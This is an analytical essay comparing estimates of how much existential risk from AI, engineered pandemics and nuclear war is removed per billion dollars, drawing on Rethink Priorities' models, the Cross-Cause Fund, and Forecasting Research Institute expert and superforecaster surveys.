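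A secondary account of the default settings gives two inconsistent figures for the cost of reducing existential risk. The first is $8 billion to $20 billion for a 0.6% (60 basis point) reduction, which works out to $133 million to $333 million per basis point. The second is $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point.

| Reading of the default | Dollars per basis point | bp per billion |
|---|---|---|
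| Quoted price | $1.6 million to $4 million | 250 to 625 |
| 0.6 percentage points for $8 billion to $20 billion | $133 million to $333 million | 3 to 7.5 |
| 0.6% of a 10% risk for the same sum | $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion | 0.3 to 0.75 |

The quoted price is almost certainly wrong. At that rate, a billion dollars would remove between a quarter and five-eighths of the AI risk Ord estimates. Rethink Priorities say they thought it implausible for any single project, "even a massive billion-dollar megaproject", to remove a significant portion of the risk from any threat. The other two readings both fit that view. They may have intended the lowest rate, because their model measures a project's effect as a proportional cut in yearly risk, so 0.6% could be a share of the risk instead of a fall in percentage points.

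With a long future, the results are still unstable after 150,000 runs. A $100 million project that removes 3.2 bp per billion, as in scenario 6, changes the probability of catastrophe by 0.32 bp. If it never backfires, it changes the outcome in about five of the 150,000 runs, and the average depends on how large the future is in those five. When projects can also backfire, the average switches between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next, and Rethink Priorities needed billions of runs to get a stable answer.

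More runs reduce this noise but don't correct mistaken assumptions. For example, the model draws each input independently, so a project in the model is no more likely to backfire in a world where humanity could spread quickly through space. If backfiring were more likely in such a world, the expected value of existential risk work could be hugely negative. Nobody knows whether it is, and Rethink Priorities calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

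### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 the same organisation, Rethink Priorities, launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a successor model to divide real donations among specialist funds in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk (Rethink Priorities, 2026). Three of these funds work on existential risk: Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed only a little over $700,000.

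For each fund, the model uses the value of the next dollar and the rate at which that value falls as more money arrives. Rethink Priorities ask the funds for data where they can and otherwise make their own estimates from existing research and expert opinion. Staff, outside experts and the fund managers provide the curves for diminishing returns. Fund managers know their grants best, but they have a reason to believe they could use more money well. Longview has also given grants to Rethink Priorities, who disclose this and say they estimate each fund's value independently.

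Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* takes readers through the calculation with data from March 2026. The score of a fund is:

score = moral weight × sum over all periods of (benefit in the period × discount factor)

The donor in this example cares only about humans, has no aversion to risk and gives benefits more than 500 years away a tenth of the weight of benefits today. Preventing extinction protects so many future people that Sentinel Bio's distant benefits come to about 10^32 years of life. Applying the donor's weight of 0.1 gives a score of about 10^31.

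| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score when sceptical of the best outcomes | Share of its own risk removed per dollar, relative to the AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 | About 30 |
| Longview nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 | About 1,000 |
| Longview AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 | 1 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 | – |

To convert the scores to basis points, we need the model's estimate of how many years of life the future will contain. But that number largely cancels when we compare the three risk funds. If surviving any of the three dangers leads to the same future, a dollar to Sentinel Bio or the nuclear fund removes about ten times as much existential risk as a dollar to the AI fund.

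The last column of the table shows why this result is surprising given Ord's risk estimates. Ord puts the risk from AI at three times the risk from engineered pandemics and 100 times the risk from nuclear war. For the funds to score as they do, Sentinel Bio would have to remove about 30 times as large a share of pandemic risk per dollar as the AI fund removes of AI risk, and the nuclear fund would have to remove about 1,000 times as large a share of nuclear risk.

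Part of this 30-fold gap is plausible because the other fields are smaller. Coefficient Giving's AI budgets for 2024 to 2026 are about six times its biosecurity budgets. If returns are logarithmic, that would account for a factor of about six. The remaining factor of about five must come from a different view of the risks, better projects or a greater chance that AI work does harm.

The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the earlier models. If AI safety removed 21 bp per billion dollars at the margin, biosecurity would have to remove more than 200 bp, which is over 60% of the total risk Ord assigns to engineered pandemics. If biosecurity removed 2.5 bp, the more optimistic figure derived from the 2017 paper, AI safety would remove 0.25 bp.

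### Why Sentinel Bio gets the first $10 million

In the Rethink Priorities example, all $10 million goes to Sentinel Bio, because the model allocates each instalment to the fund with the highest score. Sentinel Bio scores about 1% higher than the nuclear fund. The inputs are far less accurate than that, so a slightly different estimate would have sent all the money to nuclear work.

With $100 million, the model pays out ten instalments of $10 million and lowers a fund's score after each one it receives. The nuclear fund gets the next $10 million, and by the end Sentinel Bio has $60 million and the nuclear fund has $40 million. Sentinel Bio gets an instalment when it already has $40 million and the nuclear fund has $30 million, so its score must fall more slowly than the nuclear fund's. It gets another when it already has $50 million, so its score must still be higher than that of the AI fund,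 which has received nothing. This means Sentinel Bio has kept at least a tenth of its starting score.

The AI fund gets nothing, but this result seems fragile too. The sceptical setting gives full weight to the worst outcomes but almost none to the best 2.5%. The AI fund's score under this setting is −2.71 × 10^31, about 25 times as large in magnitude as its positive score in the risk-neutral case. The expected harm in the model must therefore be at least roughly 2.7 × 10^31, and the expected benefit only slightly larger. Lowering the benefit by 4% would make the AI fund harmful on average, and raising it by less than 40% would put the fund ahead of Sentinel Bio. Researchers disagree about the benefits of AI safety work by far more than 40%.

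The sceptical setting discounts the best outcomes but not the worst. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of removing 1 bp of risk, a 1% chance of adding 1 bp and otherwise no effect. On average it removes 0.01 bp. The setting gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces the weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. This cuts the project's expected benefit by more than 95% and leaves its expected harm unchanged, so the project looks harmful overall. A donor can have good reasons to distrust very optimistic scenarios, but someone who distrusts extreme forecasts in general should also discount the most pessimistic ones.

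In the walkthrough, changing only this setting moves the whole $10 million from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell. Donors who are unsure which attitude is right must decide how to combine the two. If a donor is 80% confident in the sceptical view, the model can split the money in proportion, giving $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. It can also average the scores, which gives Sentinel Bio everything because 20% of 10^31 is far more than GiveWell's 20,000.

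The real fund blended nine such methods at launch and applied them to 14 sets of moral and empirical assumptions. Five of those sets, with 30% of the total weight, ignored everything more than 100 years away. The published division of money is therefore a compromise between views that disagree about far more than the cost of removing a basis point of risk, and inferring that cost from it would be a mistake. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* warns that the division among the catastrophic-risk funds deserves less confidence than the rest, because it relies on highly uncertain assumptions about how much of the risk comes from each source. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* adds that small changes in those assumptions can move a large part of the budget.

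Readers also worried about relying on one team. One commenter on the forum where the fund was announced argued that half the researchers had a history of supporting animal welfare work and that none seemed to specialise in global health. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, replied that the commenter had not identified the main contributors, and asked critics to point to specific inputs that were wrong. He accepted that no organisation in effective altruism was unbiased on the question, and said he wished other groups would build rival models. A rival model would help more than a better-balanced team, because donors would have some reason to believe a ratio that two teams had reached independently.

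### The 40% discount for AI disruption

At launch, the model also reduced the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, because an AI catastrophe could kill the people other charities had helped. Advanced AI could also make current projects pointless without killing anyone. Rethink Priorities had defined the discount as the probability of a near-term catastrophe, so a 40% chance would mean a 40% cut. Davis described it more broadly and thought 40% was enough to cover both possibilities.

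Davis told readers of the Rethink Priorities announcement that he arrived at the number by informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and then using his own judgment. He called it "definitely an approximation" and hoped to replace it with a formal survey.

One commenter doubted that the fund should give 46% of its money to animal welfare when AI might soon transform the world. Davis answered that charities can adapt, and that AI might make some animal work cheaper by monitoring farms. The commenter suspected that organisations would find changing direction harder than Davis assumed.

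The same commenter questioned applying the full discount to biosecurity, because its experts could switch more easily to new threats. Davis partly agreed, since some AI disasters would involve an engineered pathogen and protective equipment could therefore also help against AI risk. He thought biosecurity and nuclear work might eventually need their own discounts. This objection is the most important one for comparing existential risks, because a flat discount implausibly treats a respirator stockpile and a cage-free campaign as equally vulnerable to advanced AI.

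Another reader couldn't tell what a setting of 20% or 50% meant, and thought the model's estimate of each charity's effect should already account for AI.

According to Davis, raising the discount to 90% gives little more to the AI fund and less to catastrophic risks overall because biosecurity and nuclear work lose value. He attributed this to the way the model combines returns, attitudes to risk and worldviews. Another, simpler reason in the risk-neutral example is that the AI fund's low starting score matters more than the discount. Sentinel Bio's first dollar is six times as valuable as the AI fund's at a 40% discount and still slightly more valuable at 90%.

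Rethink Priorities have since replaced the flat discount with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective. They now model separately the chance that extinction cuts a project's benefits short. The separate multipliers answer the objection about treating every cause alike, although each is still a best guess.

### What a government could justify

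Governments can also apply one method to many risks, the cost-benefit analysis they already use for road safety and pollution. If the United States spent $400 billion over a decade on measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and this lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points (10 bp), the reduction would be 0.025 bp per billion dollars. That is half of Open Philanthropy's conservative floor, so a philanthropist with better options should not fund the package.

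At the value usually placed on a life in the United States, each basis point of risk removed is worth about $340 billion to the country's present population. For the American government, removing ten basis points would therefore bring $3.4 trillion in benefits, more than eight times the cost. This excludes the benefits to people in other countries and future generations.

Cost-benefit analysis therefore supports much more government spending on catastrophic risk, and this spending wouldn't require voters to make sacrifices for people in the distant future. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis may also reduce risk almost as much as one built around future generations, because a government that had already paid for every reduction costing less than $340 billion per basis point might find few others worth having, however much it cared about future generations.

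The package's benefits would still equal its cost if it removed only 1.2 bp, so the argument holds even if the assumed reduction is much too high. But the models of AI spending differ so widely that their results fall on both sides of that threshold. At the rate in Jones's baseline, $400 billion would remove about 0.5 bp, and the benefit to Americans would be less than half the cost. If each doubling of the $3 billion spent so far removed 5% of a 10% risk, as Hazem's rule assumes, $400 billion would remove about 300 bp.

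## Expert forecasts of what specific measures would do

In most of the models so far, one person or a small team guessed how much of a risk the money would remove. A survey can instead ask dozens of specialists and give them hours to think. Each participant estimates the chance of a catastrophe, then the chance if governments adopted a particular measure. If the answers are 4% and 3%, the measure would remove a quarter of the risk, or 100 bp. Participants don't have to assume a budget, because they estimate the effect of the measure rather than of the spending that might bring it about.

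Questions that ask forecasters how a measure would change the risk need careful wording. Someone who learns that Russia and the United States will sign an arms treaty might lower their estimate of the risk because the treaty limits weapons, or because the signing shows that relations have improved. Only the first is an effect of the treaty, so participants who count both will overstate how much it reduces the risk.

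The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, has run surveys of this kind on nuclear war and on epidemics that people cause with the help of AI.

### Six nuclear policies

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people who had beaten experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on the questions. Participants estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%.

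Participants then judged six policies, and had to count only the effects that each policy itself would cause. They also estimated the chance that governments would adopt each policy if work began within three years, with and without $500 million for a non-profit campaigning for it. The table gives medians, with the absolute reduction in brackets.

| Policy | Risk removed, experts | Risk removed, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance with $500 million, experts |
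|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% (85 bp) | 15% (10 bp) | 15% | 25% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% (50 bp) | 10% (10 bp) | 15% | 30% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% (50 bp) | 7% (4 bp) | 20% | 30% |
| All nuclear states ratify the test ban | 10% (5 bp) | 5% (1 bp) | 6.5% | 10% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% (10 bp) | 3% (2 bp) | 10% | 20% |
| Treaty to stop making bomb material | 9% (1 bp) | 3% (1 bp) | 5% | 6.5% |
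| All six together | 50% (200 bp) | 42% (30 bp) | – | – |

The communications network would link the leaders of every nuclear-armed state over secure lines. In a failsafe review, each government would look for ways that a false alarm, a malfunction or human error could lead to a launch. Both groups liked these two policies best. Sceptics of the network pointed out that some states don't use the hotlines they already have. About a tenth of participants thought that ending the president's sole authority would raise the risk, because it would slow the American response in a crisis and weaken deterrence.

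The percentages and basis points don't match, since a quarter of a 5% risk is 125 bp, not 85 bp. This is because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, and the expert with the median answer differs between sets. A funder who gives every expert equal weight should use the mean instead. It must be at least 130 bp, because a quarter of the experts thought the network would remove at least 440 bp and another quarter thought it would remove at least 85 bp.

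The forecasts for all six policies together are a rough check on the separate forecasts. If the policies worked independently, the experts' medians would combine to a 65% reduction, so their forecast of 50% allows for some overlap. The superforecasters' medians would combine to 36%, but they forecast 42% for the whole package. This could be because the policies reinforce one another, or because people underrate small effects when they judge them one at a time.

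### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed laboratory experiments.

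The experts also imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, this raised the median forecast to 1.25%. Two sets of safeguards then brought it down to 0.4%:

- AI companies would keep their most capable models' weights private and make it harder for users to get around the models' refusals.
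- Large economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Together, the safeguards remove 68% of the risk, or 85 basis points in a single year. They remove nearly all the risk that AI had added but little of the risk that existed before.

This reduction depends on how much the experts had to assume AI would help non-experts. If AI never helps them that much, the safeguards have less risk to remove. A reduction of 85 bp is almost three times the entire 30 bp baseline, so the safeguards couldn't remove that much risk in the scenario the experts thought most likely.

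### From a forecast to basis points per billion

These surveys omit two estimates that a funder needs: the effect of spending on the chance that governments adopt the measure, and the fraction of prevented deaths that would have come from catastrophes from which humanity would never recover.

The nuclear survey covers the first step. The experts' median chance that a communications network would be adopted is 10 percentage points higher with $500 million in funding. Multiplying that increase by the network's 85 bp risk reduction gives 8.5 bp, or 17 bp per billion dollars. The same calculation gives 1.6 bp per billion for the superforecasters. But comparing the median chances with and without the money overstates the effect experts expected from it. The median expert thought the money would multiply the chance of adoption by only 1.4, which lowers the experts' result to about 10 bp per billion.

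These figures are all in basis points of nuclear catastrophe, not existential risk. Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of a policy's value may come from preventing wars far larger than the one they asked about. Converting the figures to existential risk requires an estimate of a war's long-term damage from another source, such as the 2% that Ord's figures imply or the 42% from the resilient-foods survey. Even 2% may be too high here, because a war between India and Pakistan could kill 10 million people without drawing in Russia or the United States.

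The biological study has no forecast of adoption. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the Institute for Progress, estimates that about 80% of commercial providers must screen their orders before the risk falls meaningfully, and finds that two decades of voluntary measures haven't achieved this. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, however, describes growing political momentum in the United States, where both the Biden and Trump administrations have acted on screening.

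Screening itself is cheap. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a customer has a legitimate purpose. If companies fill 10 million such orders a year, which is only a guess, the checks cost about $12.5 million. Suppose that screening accounts for half of the 85 bp reduction. The remaining question is how many of these epidemics would be existential:

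- Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 1 in 10,000 for pandemics that start in laboratories. The checks would then remove about 0.3 bp of existential risk per billion dollars.
- If Ord's 1 in 30 chance for the century comes entirely from epidemics as frequent as the experts expect without safeguards, about 1 in 38 would be existential. The checks would then remove about 90 bp per billion.

A donor would more likely pay for a campaign for a screening law than for the checks themselves. The last column of the table assumes that the law lasts ten years and that $500 million raises its chance of passing by 10 percentage points, the same effect the nuclear experts expected for the communications network.

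| | Nuclear network, experts | Nuclear network, superforecasters | DNA screening law, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of mass deaths if adopted | 85 bp | 10 bp | 425 bp |
| Extra chance of adoption from $500 million | 10 points | 8 points | 10 points, assumed |
| bp of mass-death events per billion | 17 | 1.6 | 85 |
| Existential bp per billion, lower conversion | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
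| Existential bp per billion, higher conversion | 7 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The nuclear campaign is slightly more cost-effective than bed nets for a donor who counts only people alive today, given the experts' answers and Ord's figures. Given the superforecasters' answers, it falls below even Open Philanthropy's floor of 0.05 bp per billion dollars. The screening law's place in this comparison is very uncertain, because the two assumptions about how often an epidemic becomes existential differ by a factor of more than 250. The case for screening is stronger when based on expected lives saved rather than existential risk. Cutting the annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 42 bp would save at least 420 lives a year in expectation, worth over $4 billion at the value the US places on a life.

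### The nearest equivalents for AI takeover

There appears to be no comparable survey of a large panel of human experts on how much a specific law or safety measure would reduce the risk of AI takeover, though several projects come close.

In 2023 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered the average question, and the organisers described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience". Many of the questions were about intermediate outcomes. For policies on computer hardware, for example, participants forecast whether more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. Estimating the change in existential risk would also require a forecast of how much an extra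 competitor affects that risk.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed a much larger panel of 272 experts, who compared business as usual with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible and cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, and five with the mitigations. However, a catastrophe could mean as little as $100 billion in damage, and a funder can't buy "pragmatic mitigations" without knowing which ones the experts had in mind.

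In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 5% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 1% if it is slow. The difference of 400 bp is probably more than the risk a treaty would remove by slowing progress. Progress could also be slow because the technology had reached its limits, and a world where AI can't become dangerous is safer than one where a treaty holds it back.

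AI models have started to make these forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people. Their median for 2050 was 6%, with answers from 1.5% to 7.5%. Its white paper includes preliminary forecasts conditional on policy, which deserve caution for now. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, although models have improved since.

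### Whether people can judge these effects

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2045, and most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within six months. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack happened, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, since a 20% chance of an attack implies an 80% chance of none.

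One forecast of a causal effect can now be compared with the actual result. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. It randomly chose which of them could use AI models from the summer of 2025 as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

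| Share of novices who finish all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, so knowing the subject didn't help in judging the effect. With only 17 virologists and a single trial, the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

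Forecasters have erred the other way on AI progress, by underestimating it. Most participants in the 2025 biological study thought AI wouldn't match the team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that over 18 months, superforecasters underestimated AI by more than AI experts did. A funder therefore can't assume that superforecasters are more reliable than specialists on every subject, or the reverse.

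The o3 result also raises doubts about the conditional answers. Experts in the 2025 study had said that such a result would raise the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters several months after o3 had met the condition, and the median forecast was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The median fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned that the novices had failed. The two groups were different people, and some in the second may not have known about o3. Still, if the first group's conditional forecast had predicted well what informed people would conclude, the second group's median should have been well above 0.3%.

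Panels also disagree in ways that are hard to explain. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives results from an earlier forecasting tournament, in which experts' forecasts implied a 0.18% to 0.35% chance per year, up to 2050, that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people). The later experts gave a similar chance to an epidemic that kills 100,000.

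Very small probabilities are even harder to estimate. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London, and their highest estimate was four million times their lowest (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Small effects are also hard to forecast. A $10 million project might need to remove only 0.1% of nuclear risk to be worth funding, and nobody can tell 0.1% from zero by judgment alone. In the nuclear survey, 42% of experts thought a treaty on bomb material would make no difference, but the median answer was a 9% reduction. Expert forecasts suit a measure that every nuclear-armed state would have to join. For an ordinary grant, such as one for a report or a year of unofficial talks, they can at best show whether the policy the grant promotes would be worth having.

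Better tests may be possible. The Institute is trying out forecasts on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play from there many times to measure the decision's effect, then compare that effect with the forecast. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts might be similar in both.

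## Whether the effect of money is less certain than the size of the risk

People can disagree about what a billion dollars achieves because they disagree about the size of a risk or about the share of it that money removes. Within one cause, such as AI, a funder can ask which of the two is less certain. A funder choosing between causes can also ask which differs more from cause to cause. Better forecasts would help most if the size of the risk is the main unknown, while studies of what grants have achieved would help more if the main unknown is the share removed.

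An estimate in bp per billion already includes the size of the risk, so comparing the effect of money with the risk requires dividing the estimate by the risk. This gives the share of the risk that a billion dollars removes. Hazem's published and corrected estimates differ almost entirely because they assume different risks. The published estimate is about 1 bp per billion for a risk of 75 bp, and the corrected one is about 35 bp per billion for a risk of 2,500 bp, so the shares are 1.3% and 1.4%.

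### How far apart the risk estimates are

The best source that covers all three causes is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In teams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made and discussed forecasts, and they could win prizes for good arguments. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

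| Group | Outcome | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 0.074% |
| Experts in each field, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 0.55% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe in 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% | – | – |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | – | – |
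| Highest divided by lowest | | 66 | 275 | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert medians for pathogens and nuclear weapons come from very few people. Only seven specialists answered on pathogens, and the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* draws on 13 nuclear experts. The institute also recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk. The nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity at 8%, twice the superforecasters' 4%, but their figure for extinction was over seven times the superforecasters'. The two groups therefore disagreed more about what would follow a nuclear war, especially how severe a nuclear winter would be, than about whether a war would happen.

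The newer AI surveys reached different kinds of people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% and mean 16.2%, with the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. The respondents to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) were also self-selected, because people rarely become leaders in AI safety if they think the risk is tiny. The 59 leaders gave estimates from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

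Part of the 66-fold gap for AI comes from definitions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%, so counting all takeovers rather than only those that lead to extinction could account for a factor of four.

The date of the forecasts also matters, because the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters raised their median probability of AI-caused extinction from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, which looks much more likely now than it did then. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

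Medians also leave out most of the disagreement between individuals. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converts the tournament's forecasts to yearly risks and excludes people who answered exactly zero. The 95th-percentile forecast was 489,000 times the 5th-percentile forecast for AI, and 5,760 times for nuclear weapons.

Longer discussion doesn't seem to close the gap either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed discussed the question together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

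### Combining two ranges

Because the risk and the share removed multiply, it's easiest to compare their ranges on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. If the two are independent and each range is a 90% interval, roughly symmetrical on that scale, the ranges combine as follows:

(log of the range for bp)² = (log of the range for the risk)² + (log of the range for the share)²

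Suppose the risk spans a factor of 30, about the gap between the superforecasters and Ord on AI, and the share spans a factor of 700. The base-10 logarithms of these factors are 1.48 and 2.85, and their squares, 2.18 and 8.09, add up to 10.28. The square root of that sum is 3.21, so the product of the risk and the share spans a factor of about 1,600. Multiplying the two ranges would give 21,000, which is too wide because the risk and the share will rarely both be at their extremes. The share accounts for 79% of the variance (8.09 of the 10.28).

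The result changes if people who think a risk is high also think it is hard to reduce. This is common in AI safety. A commenter on one of Thomas Kwa's forum posts cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, which considers the danger extreme and saw no promising way to solve the core problem. With a correlation of −0.5 between the two logarithms, the product spans a factor of about 290 instead of 1,600. Someone who estimates the risk to be ten times higher would then, on average, expect a billion dollars to remove only 9% more basis points, so agreeing on the size of the risk would do little to help such a community agree on how much risk the money removes.

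The correlation could also be positive. Someone who thinks AI companies will solve the problem themselves will expect both a low risk and little benefit from donations. With a correlation of +0.5, the product spans a factor of about 6,400.

Correlation also makes it wrong to multiply an average risk by an average share. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) illustrates this with a box that is equally likely to contain a nearly impossible puzzle with a $1,000 prize or an easy one with a $1 prize. An attempt is worth less than $1, because the $1,000 prize comes with the nearly impossible puzzle. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success, about a half, gives $250.

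The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose it is equally likely that the risk is 30% and a billion dollars removes 0.1% of it, or that the risk is 1% and a billion dollars removes 10% of it. Multiplying the average risk by the average share removed gives 78 bp per billion, but the correct average is 6.5 bp.

### AI

The factor of 700 comes from Sempere's range for AI safety research, 0.8 to 556 bp per billion dollars. That range includes uncertainty about total existential risk, which Sempere puts at 7% to 30%, a factor of 4.3. Without that uncertainty, a factor of about 590 remains for the share of the risk that a billion dollars removes. Uncertainty about that share accounts for 95% of the variance.

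Estimates by different people give a less clear answer. The table shows each estimate divided by the risk it assumes. For Sempere's two estimates, that risk is 18.5%, the midpoint of his range.

| Estimate | bp per billion | Assumed risk | Share removed by a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 0.0012 | 1% | 0.0012% |
| Sempere, with diminishing returns | 2 | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| Lifland, from an 80,000 Hours guess | 3.3 | 10% | 0.33% |
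| Sempere, average so far | 37 | 18.5% | 2% |
| Hazem's rule after $3 billion | 21 | 10% | 2.1% |
| Oxford Prioritisation Project | 17 | 5.4% | 3.1% |

Estimates of the share of risk removed span a factor of about 2,600, while estimates of the risk itself span a factor of 66, so the shares account for 78% of the variance. Without Jones, who had no data on effectiveness, the shares span a factor of only 29 and account for 39%. That narrower range is probably misleading, because most of the remaining estimates start from a guess that doubling the field would remove between 3% and 10% of the risk, and people in the field tend to borrow such guesses from each other.

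For AI, there is a stronger reason to think that the effect of money is less certain than the size of the risk. Several informed people think safety spending may have raised the risk, whereas nobody thinks the risk itself could be negative. Luke Muehlhauser has said that almost all the AI governance projects he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. A logarithmic scale can't show a negative effect, so every comparison on such a scale understates the uncertainty about what money does.

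The tournament's individual forecasts of the risk can't be fairly compared with Sempere's range for the share, because the forecasts show disagreement among some 160 people and the range shows one person's own uncertainty. The forecasts span a factor of several hundred thousand and Sempere's range a factor of 700, so the size of the risk seems less certain than the share. But if all the forecasters had estimated the share, their answers would surely have been much further apart than Sempere's range. The researchers behind the Institute's AI panel could separate the two kinds of spread because they asked each expert for a range. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation in forecasts.

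### Biosecurity and nuclear weapons

The 2017 biosecurity paper suggests that the size of the risk is less certain than the effect of money, because it assumes in every row that a billion dollars removes the same share of the risk, 0.004%. A fair test has to vary that share too, for example from the paper's 1% for existential risk to its 20% for ordinary attacks. The share then varies by a factor of 20 and the risk estimates in the first table by a factor of 275, so the risk accounts for 78% of the variance. With the paper's own risk estimates, which span a factor of 12,500, it accounts for 91%.

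For a funder who hasn't yet picked a programme, the difference between programmes is about as large as the uncertainty about the risk. Halving the risk with worldwide protective equipment, detection and building protection for $30 billion would remove about 1.7% of it per billion dollars, over 400 times the share for health systems. The size of the risk is probably the main uncertainty about any one biosecurity programme. But because a funder can choose the better programme, they should still compare programmes before paying for more research on the risk.

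For nuclear weapons, the result depends on whether losses short of extinction count. Buhl's estimate for food pilots had a 4-fold range for the chance of success, 6-fold for the effect and 10-fold for the cost, which combine to a range of about 25-fold.

| Case | Range of the risk | Range of the share per dollar | Variance due to the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Sempere's own uncertainty | 4.3 | 590 | 95% |
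| AI, different groups and models | 66 | 2,600 | 78% |
| AI, the same without Jones | 66 | 29 | 39% |
| Biosecurity, health systems | 275 | 20 | 22% |
| Biosecurity, different programmes | 275 | 420 | 54% |
| Nuclear food pilots, tournament's risk estimates | 7.4 | 25 | 72% |
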